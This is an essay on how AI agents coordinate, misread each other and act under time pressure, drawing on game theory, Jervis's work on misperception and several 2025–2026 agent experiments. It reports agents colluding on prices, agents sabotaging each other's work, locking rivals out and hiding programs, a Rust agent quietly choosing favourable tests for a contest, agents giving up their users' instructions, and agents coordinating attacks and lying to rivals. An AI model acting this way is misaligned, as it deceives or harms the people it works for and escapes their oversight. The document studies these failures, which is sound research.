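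The same thing can happen in the cluster game. Suppose A knows that B is a cooperator, but B thinks there is a 0.2 chance that A is an exploiter. Peace is possible without messages, because B's doubt is below 1/3. Then suppose that if A is a cooperator, its computer automatically sends B a proof that nobody could forge. The computers then acknowledge each other's messages automatically, and each message has a 1% chance of going missing.

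1. If A is an exploiter, it sends no proof and attacks.
2. If B receives no proof, either A is an exploiter (0.2) or A's proof went missing (0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008). The probability that A is an exploiter is now about 0.96, so B attacks.
3. If A sends its proof and hears nothing back, either the proof or the acknowledgement went missing. The proof is slightly more likely, because B could send an acknowledgement only if the proof had arrived. So there is at least a 50% chance that B is about to attack, and A attacks too.
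4. If B receives the proof, acknowledges it and hears nothing more, its acknowledgement probably never arrived. That would put A in the position described in step 3, so B attacks.

The same argument applies to every further acknowledgement. After fifty messages, each agent is certain that the other is a cooperator and certain that the other knows this, yet they still attack. They could have stayed at peace if they had not exchanged proofs.

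The open-ended chain of replies causes the problem, and real protocols can avoid it. Suppose A sends its proof once and B's computer never replies. A is 99% sure that the proof arrived, so it can hold back, and so can B when it receives the proof. Both hold back 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% A holds back while B attacks. If the protocol requires one acknowledgement and then stops, both agents hold back only when both messages arrive, about 98% of the time. Each further acknowledgement slightly lowers the chance of peace, and the sender of the last message never finds out whether it arrived. Builders should therefore fix a small number of messages in advance.

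A mediator can also help. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes Rubinstein's game so that a mediator informs both players in the same way. They can then coordinate on the riskier but more rewarding choice if messages fail rarely enough. In the cluster game, an agent that hears from the mediator needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other agent has heard too, so the system could tolerate losing up to a third of its messages. But Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that Rubinstein's result also holds with more realistic timing, and for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together.

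No protocol can remove the risk completely. Computer scientists study this with a puzzle about two generals who must attack together or not at all, and whose messengers may never arrive. Attacking is the cooperative choice. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* proves that if any message might fail to arrive, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. Therefore, any protocol that ensures neither general attacks alone also ensures that neither ever attacks. A shared clock is a partial exception, because at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Agents that already share a plan can use the clock to time it, but they can't use it to learn each other's objectives.

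This proof concerns generals who follow fixed rules and can accept no risk of attacking alone. The problem is solvable if they can choose at random and tolerate a small chance of failure. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyses a method in which one participant picks a secret number from 1 to *R* and includes it in its messages. Over *R* rounds, each participant tracks how far the chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows" has reached, and acts only if it has reached the secret number. An enemy that can destroy messages but cannot read them can make the participants disagree only by guessing the number, so the chance of disagreement is 1/*R*. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can do better against such an enemy. Reducing the risk to 1% therefore takes 100 rounds, whereas a single message is enough if the only danger is a 1% chance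 of losing it by accident.

### Spotting a liar

A message can also arrive intact but be false. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its models had to make 10 to 15 decisions about a situation they couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Each model relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and the model wasn't warned that any scout might be unreliable.

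As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally scored closer to a listener that knew who the liar was. The task didn't require a sophisticated theory of the liar's objective. One of Anthropic's comparison strategies ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it.

Real exploiters would be harder to catch than the lying scout, which followed a script. An exploiter could tell the truth until A faced a decision that mattered, so A would have no earlier contradictions to go on. Two liars could also support each other's stories. Even honest agents may provide less confirmation than the same number of independent sources, especially if they are copies of one model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a project the same name, "mvp-game-loop".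 If three sources each have a 10% chance of error, all three will be wrong in one case in a thousand if their errors are independent, but in one case in ten if they always make the same errors.

Agents can also be too reluctant to believe a lone source. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

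Anthropic concludes that making agents more trusting or less trusting of all sources would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. An agent might do better by looking at how a source disagrees with the rest. It has reason to distrust a source that contradicts others about things they also observed, as the lying scout did. If the source reports something the others had no information about, as the lone group member did, the agent has reason to ask for its evidence.

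### Agreeing without talking

In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a Bertrand pricing game, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. All the agents paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. In theory, competition in a single round should push the price down almost to 10.

When the sellers had a private channel, they colluded. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The messages were cheap talk, but the sellers shared an interest in high prices and played for several rounds, so a seller that broke the agreement would gain customers briefly and then probably face a price war. Agents that meet only once in the cluster game have no such reason to keep an agreement.

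Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, but they still colluded, using a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. A listed price is more credible than a private promise because customers can act on it. A seller that raises its price first loses sales until the others follow, so the increase is a costly signal that it wants higher prices.

Agents can match prices without understanding each other. Fully competitive sellers would also match, at a price close to 10, so the evidence of collusion is how far prices stay above 10. Copies of one model might also reach the same high price because they reason alike. An experimenter could test for this by replacing one seller with a program that raises its price at unpredictable times and seeing whether the others follow.

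## Mistaking accidents and conflicting instructions for hostility

Suppose one of B's programs stops a job that A was running on the shared cluster. B may be an exploiter, but its program may also have a bug, or B's user, unaware of A, may have told B to free up memory. A starts with a 0.2 probability that B is an exploiter, and thinks an exploiter would stop the job with probability 0.6. If A assumes that a cooperator would stop it only through a bug, with probability 0.05, A's probability that B is an exploiter rises to 0.75 and A attacks. If A also allows for conflicting instructions and raises the 0.05 to 0.3, its probability that B is an exploiter rises only to 1/3, which is just low enough for A to hold back.

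A's decision therefore depends on how often it thinks peaceful agents cause this kind of damage. Research on how governments judge each other suggests this frequency is easy to underestimate.

### Why peaceful actors look hostile

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) argues that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Jervis bases this on his impression that, historically, leaders have wrongly expected an attack more often than they have wrongly trusted an aggressor. He suggests this happens because some officials think it is their job to be suspicious, and because treating a doubtful case as hostile feels safer. He adds that people who don't see themselves as threatening find it hard to believe that anyone fears them.

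Jervis adds that leaders might not want to correct this tendency, because they may think needless tension does less harm than trusting an enemy. A cooperator in the cluster game has the same reason for caution, and attacks even when it thinks there is a 60% chance that the other agent will hold back. Because that attack is a decision about risk, an agent that then records in its notes that the other agent is hostile is treating its own caution as evidence of the other's hostility.

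People also see others as more centralized and coordinated than they are. In the late 1880s, the American and German governments tried to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own representatives were following instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy. Software agents can make the same mistake. If a script that B scheduled last week stops A's job today, A may think B intended this, even if B has since agreed to share the cluster.

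Actors who aren't hiding their intentions usually assume that others can see what they intend. According to Jervis, they also tend to attribute unwelcome behaviour to the other side's motives and overlook that it may be a reaction to something they did. Suppose agent A uses its administrator rights to clear its own stuck job, and agent B responds by locking A out of a shared folder. A knows that it meant no harm, so the lockout looks unprovoked to it.

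Jervis concludes that messages are likely to be misunderstood when sender and receiver have different background information and each assumes the other shares it. In November 1941, Washington warned General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short, who was mainly worried about sabotage, thought the warning referred to that. Washington also wrongly believed that he had seen the intercepted Japanese messages that made a surprise attack seem likely. Two AI agents are in the same position as Washington and Short whenever each has only its own user's instructions.

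A wrong interpretation can also survive a lot of evidence. Before Germany invaded Norway, the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading there. They expected the ships to break out into the Atlantic and took the ships' course as confirmation, although an invasion fleet would have started out in the same direction. Similarly, a stopped job is poor evidence of hostility if an agent with conflicting instructions would also have stopped it.

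### When firmness provokes and when it protects

If A suspects B, A can respond firmly or try to reassure B. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as a conflict in which each side's actions draw more of the same from the other. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* contrasts two explanations of how wars start, both based on Jervis's later work.

In the spiral model, one side punishes the other and expects better behaviour. The punishment angers or frightens the other side, which becomes more aggressive. The first side decides it was too lenient and punishes harder. In this way, a minor disagreement can end in war.

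In the deterrence model, one side makes a concession and expects better behaviour. The second side concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first side finally refuses, the second doesn't believe the first will fight, and pushes too far.

A small change to the cluster game shows why the wrong response makes matters worse. Suppose A is a cooperator and B can see A's response before choosing its own move. A can openly prepare to attack, which frightens a cooperator into attacking too, or it can convincingly show that it will hold back. A's scores are then

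| A's response | If B is a cooperator | If B is an exploiter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openly prepares to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Shows that it will hold back | 4 | 0 |

A loses 2 points from either mistake, so reassurance is worth trying if A thinks B is at least 50% likely to be a cooperator. When the moves were hidden, A had to be at least two-thirds sure that B would hold back, because A could gain 3 points by attacking a partner that did. If B can see the attack coming, A no longer has that chance, so it should tolerate more doubt about B.

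MIT OpenCourseWare suggests judging which model applies by asking whether the other side is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, but an aggressor that considers its demands legitimate may treat firmness as a provocation. An agent that damages A's work while following its user's instructions will often consider its demands legitimate, so there is a case for starting with an explanation. A shouldn't offer anything that would increase B's ability to attack, such as administrator rights as a gesture of goodwill.

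Better judgement would not prevent every spiral. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* shows that an arms build-up can rationally increase other states' fears even when nobody is biased. A's request for administrator rights had the same effect in the cluster game, because exploiters were more likely to make such requests. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a repeated security dilemma in which players gradually learn about each other but may misperceive each other's actions. Their model can produce spirals, lasting traps, and cycles of conflict and peace.

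### How one mistake echoes

In a repeated game, an agent can be firm at some times and forgiving at others. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used here, two players score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Geritz, 2011) describes how tit-for-tat won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments and how it has trouble when players make mistakes.

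Suppose A and B both use tit-for-tat and A defects by accident.

1. A scores 5 in that round and B scores 0.
2. B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation, so B scores 5 and A scores 0.
3. They keep swapping roles, and each averages 2.5 points a round.
4. The next accident is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both players defecting, in which case each scores 1 until there is yet another accident.

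In the long run, each player cooperates half the time, and the four combinations of moves are equally common. The average score is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

Making accidents rarer only delays the decline. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the expected score falls to about 2.4 by round 100. At 0.1%, this takes until about round 1,000. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even when accidents are arbitrarily rare.

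This calculation assumes that the two players make mistakes independently, which may not be true of copies of one model. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Two tit-for-tat players that both defect by mistake in the same round go straight to mutual defection.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random. With these scores, it can forgive one in three without letting players gain by defecting deliberately. A player that defects once scores 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2 points. If it then cooperates, it has a 1 − *g* chance of losing 3 points to retaliation, where *g* is the chance of forgiveness. The gain equals the expected loss when 3(1 − *g*) = 2, so *g* is 1/3. Forgiving less often prolongs the retaliation that follows an accident, as in the spiral model, while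 forgiving more often lets players gain by defecting now and then, as in the deterrence model.

Molander concludes that a player can be generous without the risk of exploitation, meaning that the other player can't gain by defecting. The generous player can still end up with fewer points, however. Against a player that always defects, it averages 0.67 points a round, while tit-for-tat would get 1. An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 3 points a round, the same as it would from steady cooperation, but the generous player gets only 2.17.

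Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is in the wrong. If A defects by accident, B retaliates once, A accepts this and keeps cooperating, and mutual cooperation resumes after two rounds. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) found that when both players use this strategy, it overcomes errors in carrying out a move much better than tit-for-tat, but it is vulnerable to errors in perception. If A cooperates and B mistakenly sees a defection, B retaliates. A knows it did nothing wrong, so it retaliates too. B considers its own retaliation justified, so it defects again, and the retaliation continues.

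Another strategy, Pavlov, repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5, and switches after scoring 0 or 1. The table compares the four strategies. In the second and third columns, both players use the same strategy, and for the long-run scores, 1% of moves also go wrong. The last two columns leave out accidents and the opening rounds.

| Strategy | After one accidental defection | Long-run score per round | Its score against constant defection | The constant defector's score |
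| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | Retaliation alternates until another accident | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous | Two retaliations on average | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite | One retaliation | 2.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Pavlov | One round of mutual defection | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |

Contrition looks best here, since a contrite player loses nothing extra to an exploiter. But it works only if the player that made the mistake knows about it, and an agent can't make amends for a script it has forgotten. It also doesn't help when the other player makes the mistake and shows no contrition. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that generosity is highly effective against players that haven't adapted to noise, while contrition restores cooperation even more quickly among players that have. An agent that meets strangers probably needs some generosity as well as contrition.

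AI agents can also apologize. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018) examines when guilt would benefit a player that makes mistakes in this game and can apologize for them. Exploiters can apologize too, so an apology alone is not reliable evidence that a player made a mistake. Contrite tit-for-tat backs up its apology by accepting a score of 0 for one round.

### Three agents and one program

Inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic set up a conflict of this kind with working software. It placed three copies of one model on separate virtual machines and told each to convert the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, to a different one of three languages. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

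All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing them. They protected their own versions and sabotaged the others' work. They shut rivals out of the system, automated the attacks, and disguised some of their own programs. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the runs went on.

An agent that finds its work overwritten has good evidence of interference but little evidence of intent. At the start of a run, an agent that was only doing its job would overwrite the work just as a hostile one would. Once the agents began to retaliate, however, they really were obstructing each other on purpose, so more evidence would only have confirmed their suspicion.

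Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled.

| Model | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most runs ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Runs that settled mostly did so within two hours |
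| Mythos Preview | Runs that settled mostly did so within two hours, and some truces followed a lockout |
| Mythos 5 | 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after a lockout |

In many of the truces, agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. They removed their harmful programs, left written apologies alongside the code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. Unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, who can only guess why another player defected, these agents could tell each other their reasons. When an agent said its user wanted a different language, the explanation fitted everything the others had seen and matched their own situation.

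The truces that followed a lockout are weaker evidence of trust. An agent that has already shut out its rivals risks little by making peace, since they can't easily attack it, and it might not have trusted them earlier. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked others out before resolving the conflict, and concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated.

Anthropic suspects that much of the difference between models comes from whether they consistently consider what others think and how they will react. It says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals. It also cites judgement about when to stop and defer to a person as a factor.

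A model might make peace because it understands its rivals or because it is less willing to sabotage anyone, and we can't tell which from the outcomes alone. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, connects the experiment with overeagerness, meaning that agents push too hard to finish their tasks. In one run, Mythos Preview considered locking the others out while acknowledging that this might harm "real colleagues", so it evidently didn't need to think of them as enemies to consider using force.

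Anthropic could make a simple change to the experiment and tell some agents at the start exactly what the others' users had asked for. If those agents no longer sabotaged each other, the main problem would have been that they misread each other's intentions. If they still did, the main problem would have been how far they were willing to go to finish the job.

The three agents were also copies of the same model, so each could usually predict what a rival would do from what it would do in the same position. If one was willing to accept a truce, the others probably were too. Agents from different developers might be harder to predict, and an exploiter could offer a truce just to make the others drop their defences. A single task also doesn't show how the same models would behave if losing the contest cost their users money.

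### Peace at the users' expense

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest between their versions. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over control of the code.

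Two of the three agents had therefore abandoned their users' instructions. This was arguably better for the users than hours of sabotage, since the program could not be written in all three languages. But by holding a contest and acting on the result, the agents made a choice that belonged to the users. An agent can leave that choice to them by stopping work, explaining the conflict and waiting for a person to decide.

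The contest also wasn't entirely honest. The Rust agent considered what its rivals would accept as fair and used this to win the negotiation. Anthropic credits the same ability for peace between agents, so a high truce rate is not enough to show that a model handles these conflicts well. A tester should also record whether the agents reported the conflict to their users, and whether any agent gave up a task without permission.

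### Misreadings outside the experiment

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, often trying to make them fail. The study documents failures that can happen but does not estimate how common they are.

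One case did involve a misread objective. A researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with her approval it reset its whole email setup. It then published its own version of events on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The next day, the researchers learned that another agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing her password, even though she had given Ash the secret and approved the reset. Still, the accusation had some basis, because Ash had not asked its owner before disabling the email account.

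Some other mistakes were about identity or causes. An agent called Flux read its own chat messages as coming from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. It treated the supposed copy as a colleague, and sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. Another time, an owner panicked at an apparently endless exchange between agents and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, so the owner had blamed them for behaviour that had an outside cause, much as Jervis would have predicted.

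The agents could also be too sure that a message was an attack. A researcher emailed two of them, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to cooperate. But they checked the story by asking the chat account that the impostor had supposedly stolen, and never seriously considered that the message might be true. They would also have refused an owner who had really lost control of the account. Jervis describes an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, but cautions that this doesn't show which group was more accurate. Likewise, if an agent that expects manipulation sees more of it, that doesn't show that the agent is more accurate.

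Suspicion can also spread between agents. Doug and Mira discussed a researcher who had asked each of them to move a file. Mira had done it, but Doug had refused and persuaded Mira that the requests were an attempt to probe their systems. Doug was essentially right, since the researcher was testing them. In another case, someone impersonating Ash's owner told Ash about a fabricated emergency and said that a named person was planning to harm the owner and others. Ash emailed a warning to its contacts, and recipients were asking about it within minutes. Any recipient that repeated the warning could have made it look better supported without adding evidence.

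One case follows the deterrence model closely. Ash had published the names of several researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash offered to remove his name, which was a reasonable response to a legitimate complaint. The researcher rejected that offer and each later one as inadequate, and got Ash to delete names from its memory, show him internal files and finally agree to leave the server. Ash stayed only because its owner intervened. It had recognized that the researcher was objecting to something it had done, but it didn't recognize when his demands were no longer about the published names.

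In most of the major incidents that Anderson reviews, the problem was that agents worked together when they shouldn't have. Agents built by OpenAI coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face through channels that their developers had not intended them to use, and one justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing it. Copies of Mythos 5 also coordinated across test runs that were meant to be separate. There is no sign that these agents mistook each other for enemies.

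In a third incident, a hacking group used one Claude agent to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and assign them to other Claude agents. Those agents do seem to have misread an objective, but they mistook hostile work for ordinary requests rather than the reverse. An agent that always assumed good intentions would make this mistake more often.

Anderson warns that training against one of these failures can make another worse. Agents that readily defer to their peers may collude, and agents that stick firmly to their own tasks may fight. He cites Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete at running businesses. After Anthropic introduced training to help Claude resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened its rivals in the benchmark. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic built without the training responsible. Anthropic also blamed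 training specific to business tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the aggression came from learning to resist exploitation.

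## Reasoning while the other agent keeps moving

When agent B damages agent A's work, A could often avoid misjudging B by waiting for an explanation or more evidence, but B keeps acting in the meantime. Latency, the time between an observation and the action taken in response, makes it harder to benefit from modelling another agent, because by the time A has worked out what B is doing, B may be doing something else.

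Suppose B has just requested administrator rights over the cluster, and A, a cooperator, therefore assigns a probability of 0.43 to B being an exploiter. A can attack now or first watch what B does with the rights. Suppose the probability that B would touch only its own jobs is 0.8 if it is a cooperator and 0.4 if it is an exploiter, since an exploiter might be biding its time.

If A acts at once and expects cooperators to hold back, its better option is to attack, for an expected score of 2.57. If it waits, there are two possibilities:

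- B touches only its own jobs (probability 0.63). A's doubt falls to 0.27, which is below 1/3, so A holds back and expects 2.91.
- B does something more worrying (probability 0.37). A's doubt rises to 0.69, so A attacks and expects 2.31.

The average is 2.69. Waiting therefore gains A about 0.11 points, and is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than that.

The whole gain comes from the benign result, because only that result reverses A's decision. An observation that can't change A's move has no value, even if it greatly changes A's belief.

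| A's doubt before it watches B | Expected score if A acts now | Expected score if A waits | Gain from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 3.20 | 3.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.93 | 0.27 |
| 0.43 | 2.57 | 2.69 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 |

This observation is useful only when A's doubt is between 1/7 and 1/2, and most useful at 1/3, where A is undecided. An agent short of time should therefore think longest about the partners it is least sure how to treat, which aren't necessarily the ones it suspects most.

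Waiting is risky for A because doing nothing amounts to restraint, so if B is an exploiter and strikes during the wait, A scores 0. Without that risk, A would average 1.2 against an exploiter, because watching would expose the exploiter 60% of the time. The risk outweighs the gain from waiting if an exploiter has more than a 22% chance of striking before A is ready. If the exploiter has a 1% chance of striking each second, A can wait about 25 seconds before reaching that threshold.

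A's conclusion can also go out of date. After a benign result, A is 73% sure that B is a cooperator, and it should hold back only if it is at least 67% sure that B will too. If there is more than about an 8% chance that a cooperative B has since come to see A as a threat and decided to attack, A should no longer hold back. B's objective will probably be the same a minute later, unless its user changes its instructions, but its next move and its opinion of A can change within seconds. A conclusion about B's objective should therefore stay useful for longer than a prediction of its next move.

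### When the world doesn't wait

Most tests of language-model agents pause the environment while the model thinks. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running: crossing a busy road, Snake, and Overcooked with a partner. If an agent hasn't answered when the game moves on, it makes a default move, such as standing still. The games measure time in tokens, the word fragments a model produces one after another, so the results don't depend on hardware speed.

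DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, averaged 0.92 out of 1 when each step of the game lasted 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when each step lasted 4,000. DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, did about equally well at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

These are older models, and the steps were long by human standards. In a check that measured steps in real time instead of tokens, each step lasted six minutes. R1 still scored zero in Overcooked, while V3 scored 0.57.

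A running clock can also change which model performs better. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models command small armies against each other on a map where they could see only part of the enemy's forces. With unlimited time for each turn, Kimi-K2-Thinking won every match and ranked first of 14 models. In real time, it won 21% of its matches and ranked 17th of 18.

The two contests had partly different entrants, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable, but two versions of Qwen3-30B took part in both. The version trained to reason at length won 50% of its turn-based matches and the plain version 23%, but in real time the reasoning version won 42% and the plain version 73%. Acting as often as possible wasn't the best approach either, since GLM-4.6 came first in real time but took 178 actions per game in a separate comparison, while the plain Qwen model took 492. Li and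 colleagues attribute GLM-4.6's success partly to its fast servers, which let it reason well without long delays.

*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a four-player shooting game. The models had their long-reasoning modes switched off and couldn't send each other messages. The game either waited for them to act or advanced every 250 or 40 milliseconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro typically took 3.2 seconds to choose an action.

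| Gemini 3.1 Pro's task | Game waits | Moves on every 250 ms | Moves on every 40 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect coins with three copies of itself | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Collect coins alone | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Fight three other models | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that cooperation is particularly sensitive to delay. However, Gemini's score also fell sharply when it played alone, so most of the drop was unrelated to coordinating with teammates.

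Slowness hurt Gemini less in the fights, where its score depended on how well its opponents did. It was the slowest of the five models but had the highest score. The two smallest models typically answered within a tenth of a second but hardly ever hit anything. Latency therefore matters most when a rival is both faster and skilled enough to take advantage of it.

Slow and fast models differ in many other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of delay. Wang and colleagues isolated it by adding delays of up to three seconds to the answers of one model, Qwen 3.5 27B. In the version with 250-millisecond steps, its average score fell from 0.33 to 0.12. A simple rule-based bot scored 0.34 in the cooperative coin game at both real-time speeds, higher than any of the language models.

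Newer models have the same problem. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of options instead of writing out an answer. Both played six types of single-player game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, with progress scored from 0 to 100. When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five types and averaged 43.9 to Jev's 28.3. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 and Jev 13.5.

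GPT-6.1-sol took 19 seconds per answer on average, so A had time to get only one answer from it within its 25 seconds. Jev took half a second. Speed alone didn't ensure a high score. The fastest model in the comparison took a quarter of a second and scored 7.4, while the best took 0.8 seconds and scored 16.6.

Pan and colleagues also distinguish the time a model takes to answer from the "action age", the time from the observation until the action takes effect. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model observed the board. The model took 0.82 seconds to answer, but the snake moved every 0.67 seconds. The snake had already moved down by the time it turned left, so it ran into deadly fake food. In the cluster, a queue or a permission check could delay A's action in the same way, even if A decided instantly.

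### Putting a fast agent beside a slow one

One way to reduce the problem is to run two models at once. In AgileThinker, which Wen and colleagues built from V3 and R1, the slow model reasons without interruption. Near the end of each step, the fast model reads the current game state and the slow model's unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move. When the time per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. It scored 0.89 in the real-time Overcooked test. The fast model needed enough time to use what it read. It did badly with 500 tokens and best with about 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked and 5,000 in the road-crossing game.

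The part of an agent that makes quick decisions can use fixed rules instead of a language model. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) describes an agent that does this and uses a language model for deeper reasoning about its human partner.

*DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used the slow half of the agent to model a human partner in Overcooked. GPT-4o inferred from the person's actions what they knew about the game, how they liked to work and what they were trying to do next. A smaller model used these conclusions to choose the agent's actions. On three maps, the agent scored 121, 101 and 104 points, compared with 44, 23 and 9 without the partner model. Thirty people who played with both versions much preferred the one with the partner model, and rated it about 4 out of 5, compared with about 2 for the other.

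The comparison probably exaggerates the value of understanding the partner, because removing the partner model also removed GPT-4o's help. An earlier agent with a fast and a slow half, but without this partner model, scored 99, 60 and 87. The advantage over that agent was therefore 17 to 41 points, some of which could come from other design differences.

In the cluster, the slow half could estimate B's objective, which changes slowly, while the fast half tracked B's actions. The fast half would need the age of each estimate. Otherwise it might still be using a doubt of 0.2 from before B requested administrator rights.

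A partner model may not help if the agent has to wait for it before every move. Wang and colleagues tested two changes: letting one copy of Gemini control all four players, and giving each copy a memory and several rounds of reasoning. Both improved cooperation when the game waited for decisions, but they raised the typical decision time from 3.2 seconds to 4.9 and 5.9 seconds, respectively. At 40 milliseconds per step, central control helped little or not at all, and the memory and extra reasoning lowered the score. The same memory and reasoning helped the much faster Qwen 3.5 9B at 250 milliseconds per step, because it still decided in about 0.2 seconds. A slow model like Gemini should therefore reason about its partners while it acts instead of before each move.

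### Thinking before the encounter

An agent can also do its slow thinking in advance. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol teach Jev between games. It studied Jev's failures, tried other moves in paused copies of the games, and wrote short instructions. Jev then tested drafts of these instructions with the clock running. The researchers kept new instructions only if they raised Jev's scores on separate games. In Snake, for example, Jev learned to keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end.

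Two rounds of this raised Jev's average score from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six types of game, and cost about $24 in model fees. After one round, the average reached 19.4 when both teacher and student practiced, but instructions written without any practice gave no improvement. Even after two rounds, Jev scored less than the 28.3 it had averaged without instructions when the games paused.

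A could prepare for B in a similar way. A's doubt is easier to update when written as odds, meaning the probability that B is an exploiter divided by the probability that it is a cooperator, because each update is then a single multiplication. A's original doubt of 0.2 is odds of 1/4. The request for administrator rights multiplies the odds by 3, giving 3/4, and a benign result then multiplies them by 1/2, giving 3/8. A can hold back at odds of 1/2 or less, so it does.

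Before the agents meet, a slow model could list many actions B might take and work out the multiplier for each. A simple program could then update A's doubt in well under a millisecond. The main weakness is that B might do something that isn't on the list. An exploiter that knew the list could also stick to actions that made it look harmless until it was ready to attack.

Prepared guidance may not suit every agent either. Jev's instructions raised the average scores of three other models, but one of them got worse at two types of game. Nobody tested the instructions on unfamiliar games, which would be more like meeting an unfamiliar rival.

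### Learning when to stop thinking

A fixed limit on reasoning is the same for easy and hard decisions. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide how long to reason. It practised on Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road, and the games kept moving while it reasoned. It also received new observations while reasoning, so it could revise its decision before acting. The clock started at 1,600 tokens per step and gradually sped up during training.

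Schneider and colleagues then tested the model on a version of Frogger that it hadn't practised, with only 50 tokens per step.

| How the model was trained | Lost because it didn't act in time | Lost because it chose a bad move | Won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game waited for every answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Learned when to stop | 19% | 12% | 69% |

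The first model chose well but always too late. The second often chose wrong, though it was always on time. The third was sometimes late and sometimes wrong, but it won far more often than the other two.

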